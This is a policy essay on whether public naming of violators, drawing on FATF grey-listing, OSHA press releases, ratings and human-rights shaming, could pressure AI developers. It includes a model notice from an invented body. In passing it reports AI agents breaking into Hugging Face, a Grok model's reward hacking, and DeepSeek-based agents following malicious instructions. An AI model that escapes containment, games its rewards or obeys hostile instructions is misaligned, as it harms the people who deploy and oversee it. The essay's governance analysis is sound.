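Kida and Paetzold estimated how FATF grey-listing affects capital flows, using quarterly data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Their main estimates cover 81 countries, 28 of which had been grey-listed. Many other things also affect capital flows, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating, so they used a machine-learning method called lasso to select control variables. From 2,842 candidates, they kept those that best predicted either capital flows or grey-listing, then estimated the effect of listing with these held constant. Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95%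 confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by around 3% of GDP.

The percentages refer to quarterly GDP, so for a country with an annual output of $100 billion, 7.6% is $1.9 billion. The result ranges from 4.8% when the period around the listing includes one quarter on each side to 8.2% when it includes four. Grey-listing observations made up only about 0.7% of the sample.

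Newer work finds a smaller effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same example. The study also compares flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison helps separate the effect of the listing from the effect of bad news that came out during the evaluation.

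Lagarda and Verastegui warn that estimates in this field depend on the sample, as Morse's result on bank lending does. In the 656 quarterly observations with complete data, listing is associated with a fall of about 15% in what a country's banks owe abroad. In a fuller set of 2,680 observations, the fall is about 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Governments may therefore have changed their laws because they expected financial harm, whether or not much harm occurred. That would fit the leverage condition, in which a violator acts on its own estimate of the loss.

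FATF's recommendations are voluntary, but national laws punish banks that launder money. Companies that buy from a developer on an AI list would face no comparable penalty, so they would have much less reason to stop buying. An AI body would probably need government purchasing rules or insurers to do what bank regulators do in finance.

### Objections to the FATF model

Critics have accused FATF of choosing its targets politically. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* notes that FATF's 16 founding members were high-income countries that represented most of the world's major financial centres. When FATF put Iran back on the black list in February 2020, Responsible Statecraft's *Trump administration pressures global financial watchdog to 'blacklist' Iran* (2020) described the decision as another justification for the American "maximum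 pressure" campaign. But Iran had also failed to pass two laws that its 2016 action plan required, which shows that an accusation can be both politically convenient and correct. Published criteria protect a country from invented charges, but they do less to stop members from pushing hard in one case and granting extensions in another.

The lists also name mostly poorer countries. After FATF added Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands in 2025, 12 of the listed countries were in Africa and only three were in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Part of the reason may be that poor countries have weaker controls, but they also have fewer officials to write laws and answer evaluators. FATF said in 2024 it would concentrate on richer countries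 and larger financial sectors, and give the least developed countries more time. Small AI developers would have a similar complaint about any list designed by large developers with big compliance teams.

The most serious objection is that governments comply only on paper. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet banks often fail to screen their customers, and wealthy countries are among the worst offenders. A leak from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

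FATF's record supports the same conclusion. It removed 46 of the 57 countries that were on its lists at some time between February 2010 and June 2016, typically about three years after listing them. Nine of the 46 were back on the grey list in February 2021. FATF had raised its standards in the meantime, so some of the nine may have kept their reforms but failed to meet the new standards. Lagarda and Verastegui, who consider grey-listing an effective form of pressure, say their results do not show any reduction in money laundering.

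Evidence from taxation is weaker still. *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?*, a Brookings study, compared countries whose scores narrowly placed them in the European Union's review of tax havens with countries that narrowly avoided it. The reviewed countries were much more likely to end up on a list, but the evidence that they changed their policies was mixed.

An AI developer could get off a badly designed list even more easily than a country can, by publishing a safety framework and changing nothing else.

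### A procedure for AI

The procedure starts with a private notice, and the body has to decide whether to reveal that a case exists. Revealing it makes it harder for members to bury a case against a friend, but customers may treat the news as a verdict. Keeping it secret protects an innocent developer only until the news leaks. Kida and Paetzold found that capital started to leave countries a few quarters before FATF announced their grey-listing, perhaps because local investors knew more than foreign ones. The body could keep names confidential at this stage and publish only the number of open cases and the age of each.

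The notice should set a deadline for the reply. A year suits a parliament that has to pass laws, but a developer may replace its model several times in that time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, generally gives the maker 90 days before publishing a flaw. Three or four weeks should be enough for a missing document, because the developer only has to check whether it has one. The developer should get longer to answer a claim about internal conduct, since it has to search its records. An urgent warning to customers need not wait for the reply.

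People with no stake in the outcome should then review the notice and the reply. FATF does this poorly because the governments that decide on a listing have their own disputes with the countries concerned. An AI body could appoint a panel and exclude anyone who owns shares in the accused or its competitors, earns fees from them or hopes to work for them soon. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, and a panel that excluded them all might not understand the evidence. It seems better to let former employees serve, publish their past employment, and allow the accused to object to individual reviewers without giving it a veto over the panel.

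The panel then has to grade its finding. A single list is the easiest for others to act on, since a purchasing officer can write "no listed suppliers" into a contract. But it puts developers whose conduct barely differs on opposite sides of a line. A finer scale is fairer, though few buyers would know how to act on a grade of C. FATF compromises by using two lists, and places countries on one or the other mainly by their willingness to cooperate. Morse's appendix suggests that the milder list produces much of the effect. Countries on harsher lists passed laws faster than grey-listed ones, but in the simplest model the gain levelled off towards the harshest lists. An AI body could also use two levels, and keep its confidence in the facts separate from their seriousness, so that a probable breach of an important guideline isn't confused with a certain breach of a minor one.

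When the body publishes an accusation, it must weigh proof against the safety of its sources. It should release documents and test results that readers can check for themselves, but withhold working methods for breaking a model's safeguards and details that identify a whistleblower. The panel can examine the withheld material in confidence, and the body can disclose this in the notice. Secret evidence is less persuasive than a document anyone can read, so a finding that depends mainly on it should get a lower grade of confidence.

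Every listing should come with conditions for removal that the developer can meet and others can check. The conditions should require changes in practice, not just on paper. For example, a body might require test results for the next two models, confirmed by an outside tester, rather than a new policy document. FATF sends a team to a country before removing it from the list. Removal may not fully undo the harm, though. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of lost flows returned after a country left the grey list. If developers also recover only part of what they lose, they have less incentive to reform after being listed than to avoid listing. A body can narrow this gap by announcing removals as prominently as listings and writing directly to the customers it warned.

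Finally, the body will make mistakes. The accused should be able to appeal to people who did not make the original decision, and get an answer within weeks. A correction should state plainly that the body was wrong, because "removed from the list" sounds as if the developer had reformed. Having listings expire after a year unless the panel renews them also helps keep old errors from staying on the list through neglect.

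### Who should accuse

Rival developers have the most expertise and often the best evidence. For example, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying its Claude models. But a rival gains customers if the accusation succeeds. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, makes a similar argument against the Anthropic chief executive's proposal to slow frontier development, which it says would protect established companies from newer and cheaper competitors. Joint accusations by rivals can also raise competition law problems.

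Rivals also have their own records to defend. No developer got better than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, could expect ridicule if it accused another company of failing to contain its models, but its own failure would not weaken the evidence. An accuser with a similar record should first describe its own incident and explain what it changed afterwards. OpenAI published a report on the break-in and let outsiders investigate, so it has more credibility as an accuser than a company that hid something similar. Even so, rivals are more useful for providing evidence than for deciding who is at fault.

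Independent evaluators have fewer obvious interests, but critics will look for hidden ones. The American Conservative says that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article also includes METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies, and it identifies no error in METR's findings. A family tie to a funder's co-founder is also much weaker than control over a report. But an accused competitor would certainly raise it, so the evaluator should disclose it first. The article also says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives Accenture a stake in cases against Anthropic and in cases against its competitors.

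Governments can demand documents, use intelligence and survive a lawsuit, but they seldom look neutral when they accuse a foreign company. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The commerce secretary presented the report as a sign of American dominance. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether the centre would have published the opposite result as readily. Government safety institutes also often need domestic developers' consent to test unreleased models, and they may lose access if they publicly accuse one of those developers.

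Campaign groups have no models to sell and can move quickly, as the Midas Project did with the Seoul signatories. They are well suited to pointing out failures that anyone can check, such as a missing document. They are weaker when the case depends on confidential records. Many also campaign for particular laws, which gives the accused an easy reply.

The remaining option is a secretariat, a permanent staff that works for the voluntary body as a whole. It can treat cases alike and keep records for years, but the companies that fund it could cut its budget after an unwelcome finding. Funding fixed for several years, partly from foundations or governments, would reduce this risk. Morse's appendix includes China, India, Russia and the United States among FATF's members, and that range makes a FATF listing harder to dismiss as the work of one bloc. If an AI body's members were all American companies,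 its accusation against a Chinese developer would be easier to dismiss, so it should at least put reviewers from other countries on the panel.

Dividing the work is probably best. Anyone, including a rival, could file a complaint. A safety institute or independent evaluator would test the technical claims, the panel would decide, and the secretariat would publish the decision under its own name. A campaign group that gets no answer could still publish its accusation on its own.

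### Defamation

Anyone who publishes an accusation may be sued for defamation, which means making a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A letter sent only to the accused is normally safe, because nobody else has read it. The risk of publishing depends heavily on the country. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure has to prove that the accuser knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In England, a company must first show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, but an accuser who relies on truth as a defence then has to prove that the statement is true. Government bodies generally cannot sue for defamation in either country, so accusing a state carries less legal risk, though the state may retaliate in other ways.

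Keeping an old accusation in circulation is dangerous too. World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, put London's Finsbury Park Mosque in its terrorism category based on outdated information. Thomson Reuters, which owned World-Check, apologised in 2017 and paid the mosque damages.

The wording of an accusation affects how easily it can be proved. "We found no published test results on 12 March" is easy to prove, but "The company is hiding its test results" is a claim about intent, and the accuser would need internal evidence for it. Opinions are safer when the facts behind them are stated and correct. A rich company can still sue over an accurate notice, and a small group may run out of money before it wins. A voluntary body that relies on campaign groups or individual experts should therefore promise in advance to pay for their legal defence.

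### A model notice

The developer, the agreement and the events in this example are invented.

> **Notice from the secretariat of the Frontier Testing Compact concerning Corvane Labs, 15 March 2027.** Corvane Labs has not joined the Compact and never promised to follow its guidelines. Under guideline 6, developers should publish the results of cyberattack tests by the day they release a frontier model. Corvane released Corvane 3 on 12 January 2027. We searched its website, model card and research papers on 12 March and found no such results (copies in Annex A). We wrote to Corvane on 1 February. It replied on 19 February that it had tested the model and regards the results as confidential (full reply in Annex B). Three reviewers find with high confidence that Corvane's conduct falls short of guideline 6, and they rate the seriousness as moderate. They make no finding on whether Corvane tested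 the model or whether the model is safe. One reviewer worked for a competitor of Corvane until 2023. None of the three owns shares in Corvane or a competitor, or earns fees from either. Four competitors of Corvane contribute to the secretariat's budget (amounts in Annex C). We are placing Corvane on the list of developers under review. We will remove it within 14 days if it publishes the results, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and an outside tester confirms them. The listing expires on 15 March 2028 unless the panel renews it. Corvane may appeal at any time to a panel with different members, which will answer within 21 days. If we have made a mistake, we will say so at the top of this page and write to everyone who received this notice.

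## What public naming has done to companies

A notice like the one to Corvane does damage only when other people act on it. Customers can buy elsewhere, and investors can sell their shares. Employees can leave or ask for more money, and recruits can take a different offer. Legislators can decide that voluntary promises are not enough. Companies not yet named may also change their conduct for fear of being next.

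How much the company loses depends on which of these groups cares. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) cites research showing that BP's profit margins and sales volumes fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers. An AI company's customers may react less strongly, because a missing safety report is far less shocking than an oil spill and a business that has built its software around one model has to redo work if it switches. Employees may be more sensitive. In a 1984 study that Johnson also cites, workers who were told about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher pay and became more likely to quit.

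### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence on corporate shaming comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but the first was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA did not announce the rule publicly, so employers had no reason to bargain for a penalty just below the cutoff.

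Johnson also found that after a press release, inspectors recorded 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within about 5 km, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Other research suggests that an ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%, so the shamed company's neighbours improved about one and a half times as much as if OSHA had inspected them all. Because one release reaches many workplaces, Johnson estimates that it prevents as many violations as 210 inspections. His draft conservatively estimated 40 or more, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that the effect is large. Serious injuries also fell, so employers did more than improve their paperwork.

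The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. There, employers responded to a press release about a neighbour even if their own workforce had no union. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions or higher pay only if they have some bargaining power. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) adds that the effect extended as far as 50 km and was larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

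Another possible explanation is that the press releases reminded managers of OSHA. In 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the workplaces they covered, so many managers may have given little thought to fines. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because OSHA can fine employers whether local unions are strong or weak, and the results differed between those areas. But employees can also trigger an inspection by complaining, and perhaps they complain more readily where unions are strong. If so, fear of inspections explains some of what looks like fear of workers.

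An AI body that copied OSHA's press releases would lack OSHA's power to fine. But there are few frontier developers and they all read the same news, so a warning about one would reach the rest within hours. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best of them can easily find another job, which gives them similar power if they care enough to use it. The 1,200 employees who signed the petition for a slowdown suggest that some do, at least in American companies.

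### Ratings

Ratings work differently from press releases because they cover good and bad performers alike. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred companies that an independent agency rated on their environmental performance. Investors used the ratings to choose "socially responsible" companies and avoid the others. When the agency expanded the range of companies it rated, some received their first rating for reasons unrelated to anything they had done, which allowed a comparison between rated and unrated companies.

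Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports that companies with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. Some of this could be chance. A factory that has an accidental release one year looks much better the next, even if nobody has changed anything. Comparing poorly rated companies with unrated ones helps to rule this out, if the two groups polluted about equally to begin with. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving, as the leverage condition would predict.

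Chicago Booth also describes research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, which found that companies cut emissions further when the agency rated their peers as well. A rating is presumably more embarrassing next to a competitor's better one. But good ratings may do harm. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports a study in which companies that the same agency, KLD, rated favourably in the early 1990s went on to perform worse. This is a reason for an AI body to be sparing with praise, or at least to raise its standards as companies meet them.

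Some similar evidence comes from AI. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 for ten developers in October 2023 to 58 for 14 developers in May 2024, with AI21 Labs up from 25 to 75 and Amazon from 12 to 41. Part of the rise came from a change of method, because the researchers gathered the evidence themselves for the first edition and asked the companies to submit it for the second. Still, the companies did disclose information they had not published before. In the 2025 edition the average fell to about 41, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though the researchers had also revised the indicators.

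A company can also react to a poor grade by no longer cooperating, which may be why xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey.

### Pressure in private

American chemical companies tested whether an industry can keep its members in line privately, without publicity. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

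The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and reported on its own progress. The association relied mainly on embarrassment among colleagues, such as when chief executives compared their companies' progress in a closed meeting. Its stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled no members when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

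King and Lenox analysed the toxic emissions that about 1,500 companies reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies belonged to the programme. To compare different kinds of plants, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and product would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

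Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began. In one set of models, they also improved more slowly. In a stricter set, which adjusts for lasting differences between companies, membership made no significant difference. The stricter models estimate the effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period, so they would miss a small effect in either direction. Neither set gave any sign that membership helped.

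Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached the same conclusion in a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies may have joined because they expected to have trouble cutting pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To account for this, they predicted membership from factors such as the regulations on a company's other plants, which might make the company more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Members' plants did not become cleaner than comparable plants of non-members. In several versions of the analysis, their air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, was 7% to 9% higher, which would cancel a little more than a year of the average plant's progress.

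The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, but after 1990 the improvement sped up only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards companies that had not joined. If so, membership partly protected companies from scrutiny. A voluntary AI body could easily produce the same result if it criticizes outsiders in public and deals with its own members in private.

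Both studies mostly cover the programme in its early form. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The industry had therefore accepted, at least for security, that companies should not assess their own compliance.

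### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as the most capable model yet, without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains why this looked like a broken promise. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety test results, on every major model more powerful than the existing best. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and again in Seoul in 2024.

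The demand was simple, but Google's first answers were inconsistent. On 2 April the company told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A day later its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* objected that, without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

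Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". He thought the missing test results suggested that Google had not finished testing, but said it might have finished and withheld the results until every user had the model. Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was inaccurate (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It published a longer report in late June.

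In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of a breach of trust. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. But *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google also said the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, it had declined to say whether the institute had done so.

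It is hard to say how much of this the criticism caused. Google had promised the six-page card before Fortune's article appeared, but only after Fortune had asked about it. The longer report came when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had said it would, after the 2.5 series became generally available in June. The lawmakers' letter came too late to affect either document. Naming the British institute looks most like a concession, since the letter had complained that Google had not done so.

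The company did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities at about the time of release. But new EU rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply by then, so the improvement cannot be credited entirely to the critics.

The word "experimental" let Google get around the promise without openly breaking it. OpenAI got around it another way, by publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". That claim had some basis, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a report. An accuser who wants a missing document should settle which models the promise covers before arguing about whether the company kept it.

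### xAI and Grok 4

xAI was late with both its safety framework and its test results. In February 2025 it published a framework marked as a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed this deadline. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, one day after its chatbot had praised Hitler in posts on X.

Researchers at rival companies then criticized xAI by name. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release of Grok 4 reckless. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least did some testing beforehand and published the results. That concession made his criticism harder to dismiss as rivalry.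 Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a new version of its framework. The criticism may have prompted this, but European law may have too. On 31 July xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for a framework and a report on each model. The law behind the code began to apply to new models two days later. If xAI had already done the tests, as Hendrycks said, publishing the results would also have taken little extra work.

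The company has published model cards for several later versions of Grok. Its wider record has not improved to match, judging by its failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index and Grok 4.7's reward hacking. Missing documentation also caused it less trouble with regulators than the later scandal over sexualized images that users made with Grok.

### The race to the top

A company can also put pressure on its rivals through good publicity, by doing something well and letting people notice. Dario Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies "almost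 without fail" become much more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This fits Johnson's finding that publicity works through people whose labour the employer needs. A rival can also adopt a practice to attract staff without admitting wrongdoing, which is harder after an accusation. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection. He doesn't say which practices spread this way or which companies adopted them, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in the theory that justifies the company's existence. Rivals might also have adopted the practices because of an incident or a new law.

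Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, which can do more to raise the others' standards, but that a leader also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent from further back, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the first of these admissions his main objection. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this leads its rivals to do both as well. Spreading the best company's precautions might justify some acceleration if they were enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks they are woefully inadequate, so everyone would reach the danger sooner with precautions that will not work. He sees less reason to accept the acceleration because Amodei says the method also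 works from second place.

The two disagree mainly about how much Anthropic's presence has sped up its rivals and how much risk its practices remove, neither of which anyone can yet measure. Amodei's recruits are evidence only that good practices spread. Settling the argument would also require knowing how quickly the others would have moved if Anthropic had never existed or had stayed slightly behind them.

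Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruits. People who want to work at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice they don't much care about, which would lead a rival to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway, and the rival still improves even if its reason is mistaken. The danger is that it would drop the practice if it discovered the mistake.

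In one such race, OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but by November, according to Mowshowitz, neither company was giving them the full access it had promised. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets to protect, and letting outsiders in proved expensive and annoying.

### Documents and costly restraint

Companies under public criticism publish documents fairly readily. Google released its model card, xAI released its framework, and AI21 Labs disclosed many facts about its models. There is much less evidence that criticism alone makes an AI company delay a release, limit what a model can do or spend heavily on safety. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro available throughout the dispute, and xAI did the same with Grok 4.

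The leverage condition may explain why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses ten recruits because of bad publicity, and that replacing each one costs $2 million in higher pay and lost time. That $20 million loss is far more than it would cost the company to write up tests it has already run. But if critics want it to hold back a model that would earn $300 million a month, avoiding the same loss would justify a delay of only two days.

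OpenAI's actions in April 2025 fit this pattern and show that a company can be more transparent about its rules while making them less strict. In the week that Google published its model card, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, published a safety report for them the same day, and revised the framework that governs its releases. According to Kahn and Nolan, the company stopped treating persuasion as a risk to assess before release, and said it would consider releasing a riskier model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some experts praised OpenAI for being open about the changes.

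The first year of the White House commitments had gone much the same way. Transformer reported in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mentioned this explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking skills. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said the companies had adopted the outward signs of responsible development with little follow-through.

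Critics may get documents because documents are mostly what they ask for. The British lawmakers asked Google for timetables and names, not to withdraw the model. Campaigners have good reason to do this, since a missing report is easier to prove than a reckless release. But the AI cases therefore offer little evidence of what would happen if employees and large customers demanded a delay together.

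Documents also have some value of their own. Mowshowitz says the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, often contain things that embarrass the companies or alarm everyone else. Such admissions raise the chance that outsiders will catch a real violation later. But he doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta, or for that matter Anthropic, to game if it wanted to.

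Publicity has had more effect when someone with power over the company could act on it. The employers in Johnson's study reduced injuries, but they faced workers who could bargain and inspectors who could fine them. King and Lenox describe a stronger case from the nuclear industry, whose safety institute, like the chemical association, was created by its member companies. Twice the institute gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

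## What public naming has done to states

Criticism from abroad may lead other governments to cooperate less with a country or think less of it, and may turn its own voters against a policy that embarrasses them. It has to work in these ways because no regulator has the power to shut a government's plants. Most of the evidence on whether criticism has these effects concerns human rights, because campaigners have publicly criticized governments over torture and rigged elections for decades.

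### Better laws, continued violence

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton followed 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured criticism in Amnesty International's reports and press releases, human rights articles in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at how each government behaved a year later. One scale covered political terror, such as killings, torture and disappearances, and another covered political rights, such as fair elections. Her models accounted for a country's earlier abuses, wealth, population and wars, and for whether it was a democracy or had ratified the relevant treaties.

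Governments often improved political rights after criticism, by holding elections or passing laws. They rarely reduced terror and sometimes increased it, but the increases were small. On a torture scale from 0 to 2, each additional source of criticism went with a rise of 0.047 points, so a country criticized by all three sources would score about 0.14 points worse than one criticized by none. In the main models, criticism from the three sources combined had no statistically significant effect on terror as a whole or on political rights, although the gain in political rights was clearer three years after the criticism. The evidence that publicity failed to stop violence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused more.

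Hafner-Burton thinks some leaders cannot do everything their critics ask, since it is easier to change an election law than to control every police officer and militia. When Olusegun Obasanjo became president of Nigeria after years of military rule, he opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior officers, but ethnic and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within months. Other leaders make an easy reform and then undermine it. Sani Abacha, an earlier Nigerian ruler, held local elections while his forces terrorized citizens to keep them from voting.

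A government criticised for its AI programme could do something similar, for example by publishing strict rules for commercial chatbots without changing anything at its military laboratories, which critics could not inspect.

Hafner-Burton found no sign that criticism worked better on democracies or on governments that had ratified a human rights treaty. After criticism, countries that had ratified often did worse on political rights than countries that had not. Persuading a state to sign an AI agreement may therefore do little by itself to make later criticism effective.

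### The selection problem

Critics don't choose their targets at random, which makes simple comparisons misleading. Suppose a government facing an uprising would go from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale of repression, but foreign criticism holds it to 6. A peaceful neighbour that nobody criticizes stays at 2. Comparing the two would show repression rising by two points after criticism and staying the same without it, even though the criticism kept it from rising further. The bias can also make criticism look more effective than it is. If critics speak up when abuses are at their peak, some decline would probably follow anyway.

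The severity of abuse only partly explains which countries get criticized. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for terror, but only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United States and the United Kingdom. Earlier research that Hafner-Burton cites found that Amnesty wrote more about powerful countries and those with Western backing, such as military aid.

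To reduce the bias, Hafner-Burton looked for factors that would affect how much criticism a country received but not how much it repressed its people. For terror, she used the size of the armed forces and how often the country failed to vote in the UN General Assembly. But the size of an army probably has a direct connection with repression. Both factors also predicted criticism only weakly in the terror models, and she advises particular caution about those results. Better reporting complicates the results further, because attention to a country can reveal abuses that were already happening.

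Evidence from Latin America is more encouraging. *Shame on You* (Franklin 2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments repressed challenges less after criticism of their human rights record. Many of these governments depended heavily on the United States, so the result may not apply to a more independent country. Snyder (2019) calls the evidence for a shaming strategy "at best tenuous", because the findings are mixed and the causes are hard to separate.

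### Criticism from friends and from rivals

Some of the mixed results may depend on who is criticizing. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the Universal Periodic Review, a UN procedure in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. The government under review has to say publicly which recommendations it accepts. Terman and Voeten analysed more than 40,000 recommendations and found that governments were more lenient toward allies and other strategic partners. But governments were more likely to accept criticism from a partner than similar criticism from a country with weaker ties.

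Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and a friendly state may know in advance which promises its partner is ready to make. Still, there is good reason to take a friend's criticism more seriously than a rival's, because the friend risks a useful relationship by speaking. A rival risks little and may enjoy the target's embarrassment.

Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that adversaries are quick to condemn abuses but often provoke a counterproductive response. CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview with Terman, reports that outside criticism often leads to worse conduct. According to the summary of a talk she gave on a UN procedure, adversaries also tend to choose subjects that threaten a government's status and legitimacy. A leader who gives in to such criticism looks weak at home, while one who defies it can claim to be defending the nation. In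 an essay for Public Seminar, Terman recalls that Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy in Beijing should be on "Snowden Street".

This is awkward for a voluntary AI body, because the governments most willing to criticize China are the ones Beijing is least likely to listen to, and those with more influence there have less reason to speak. Similarly, allies of the United States would be better placed than China to criticize it, but they also have more to lose. A friendly government may prefer to raise the matter privately, where it can offer something in return.

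### Voters and the Paris climate agreement

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz avoided the selection problem by deciding at random who would hear foreign criticism. In the first of their four US survey experiments, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Some read that the government then did nothing, others that it passed laws to cut emissions by 5%, and others that it kept the promise in full. Half of each group also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

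| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

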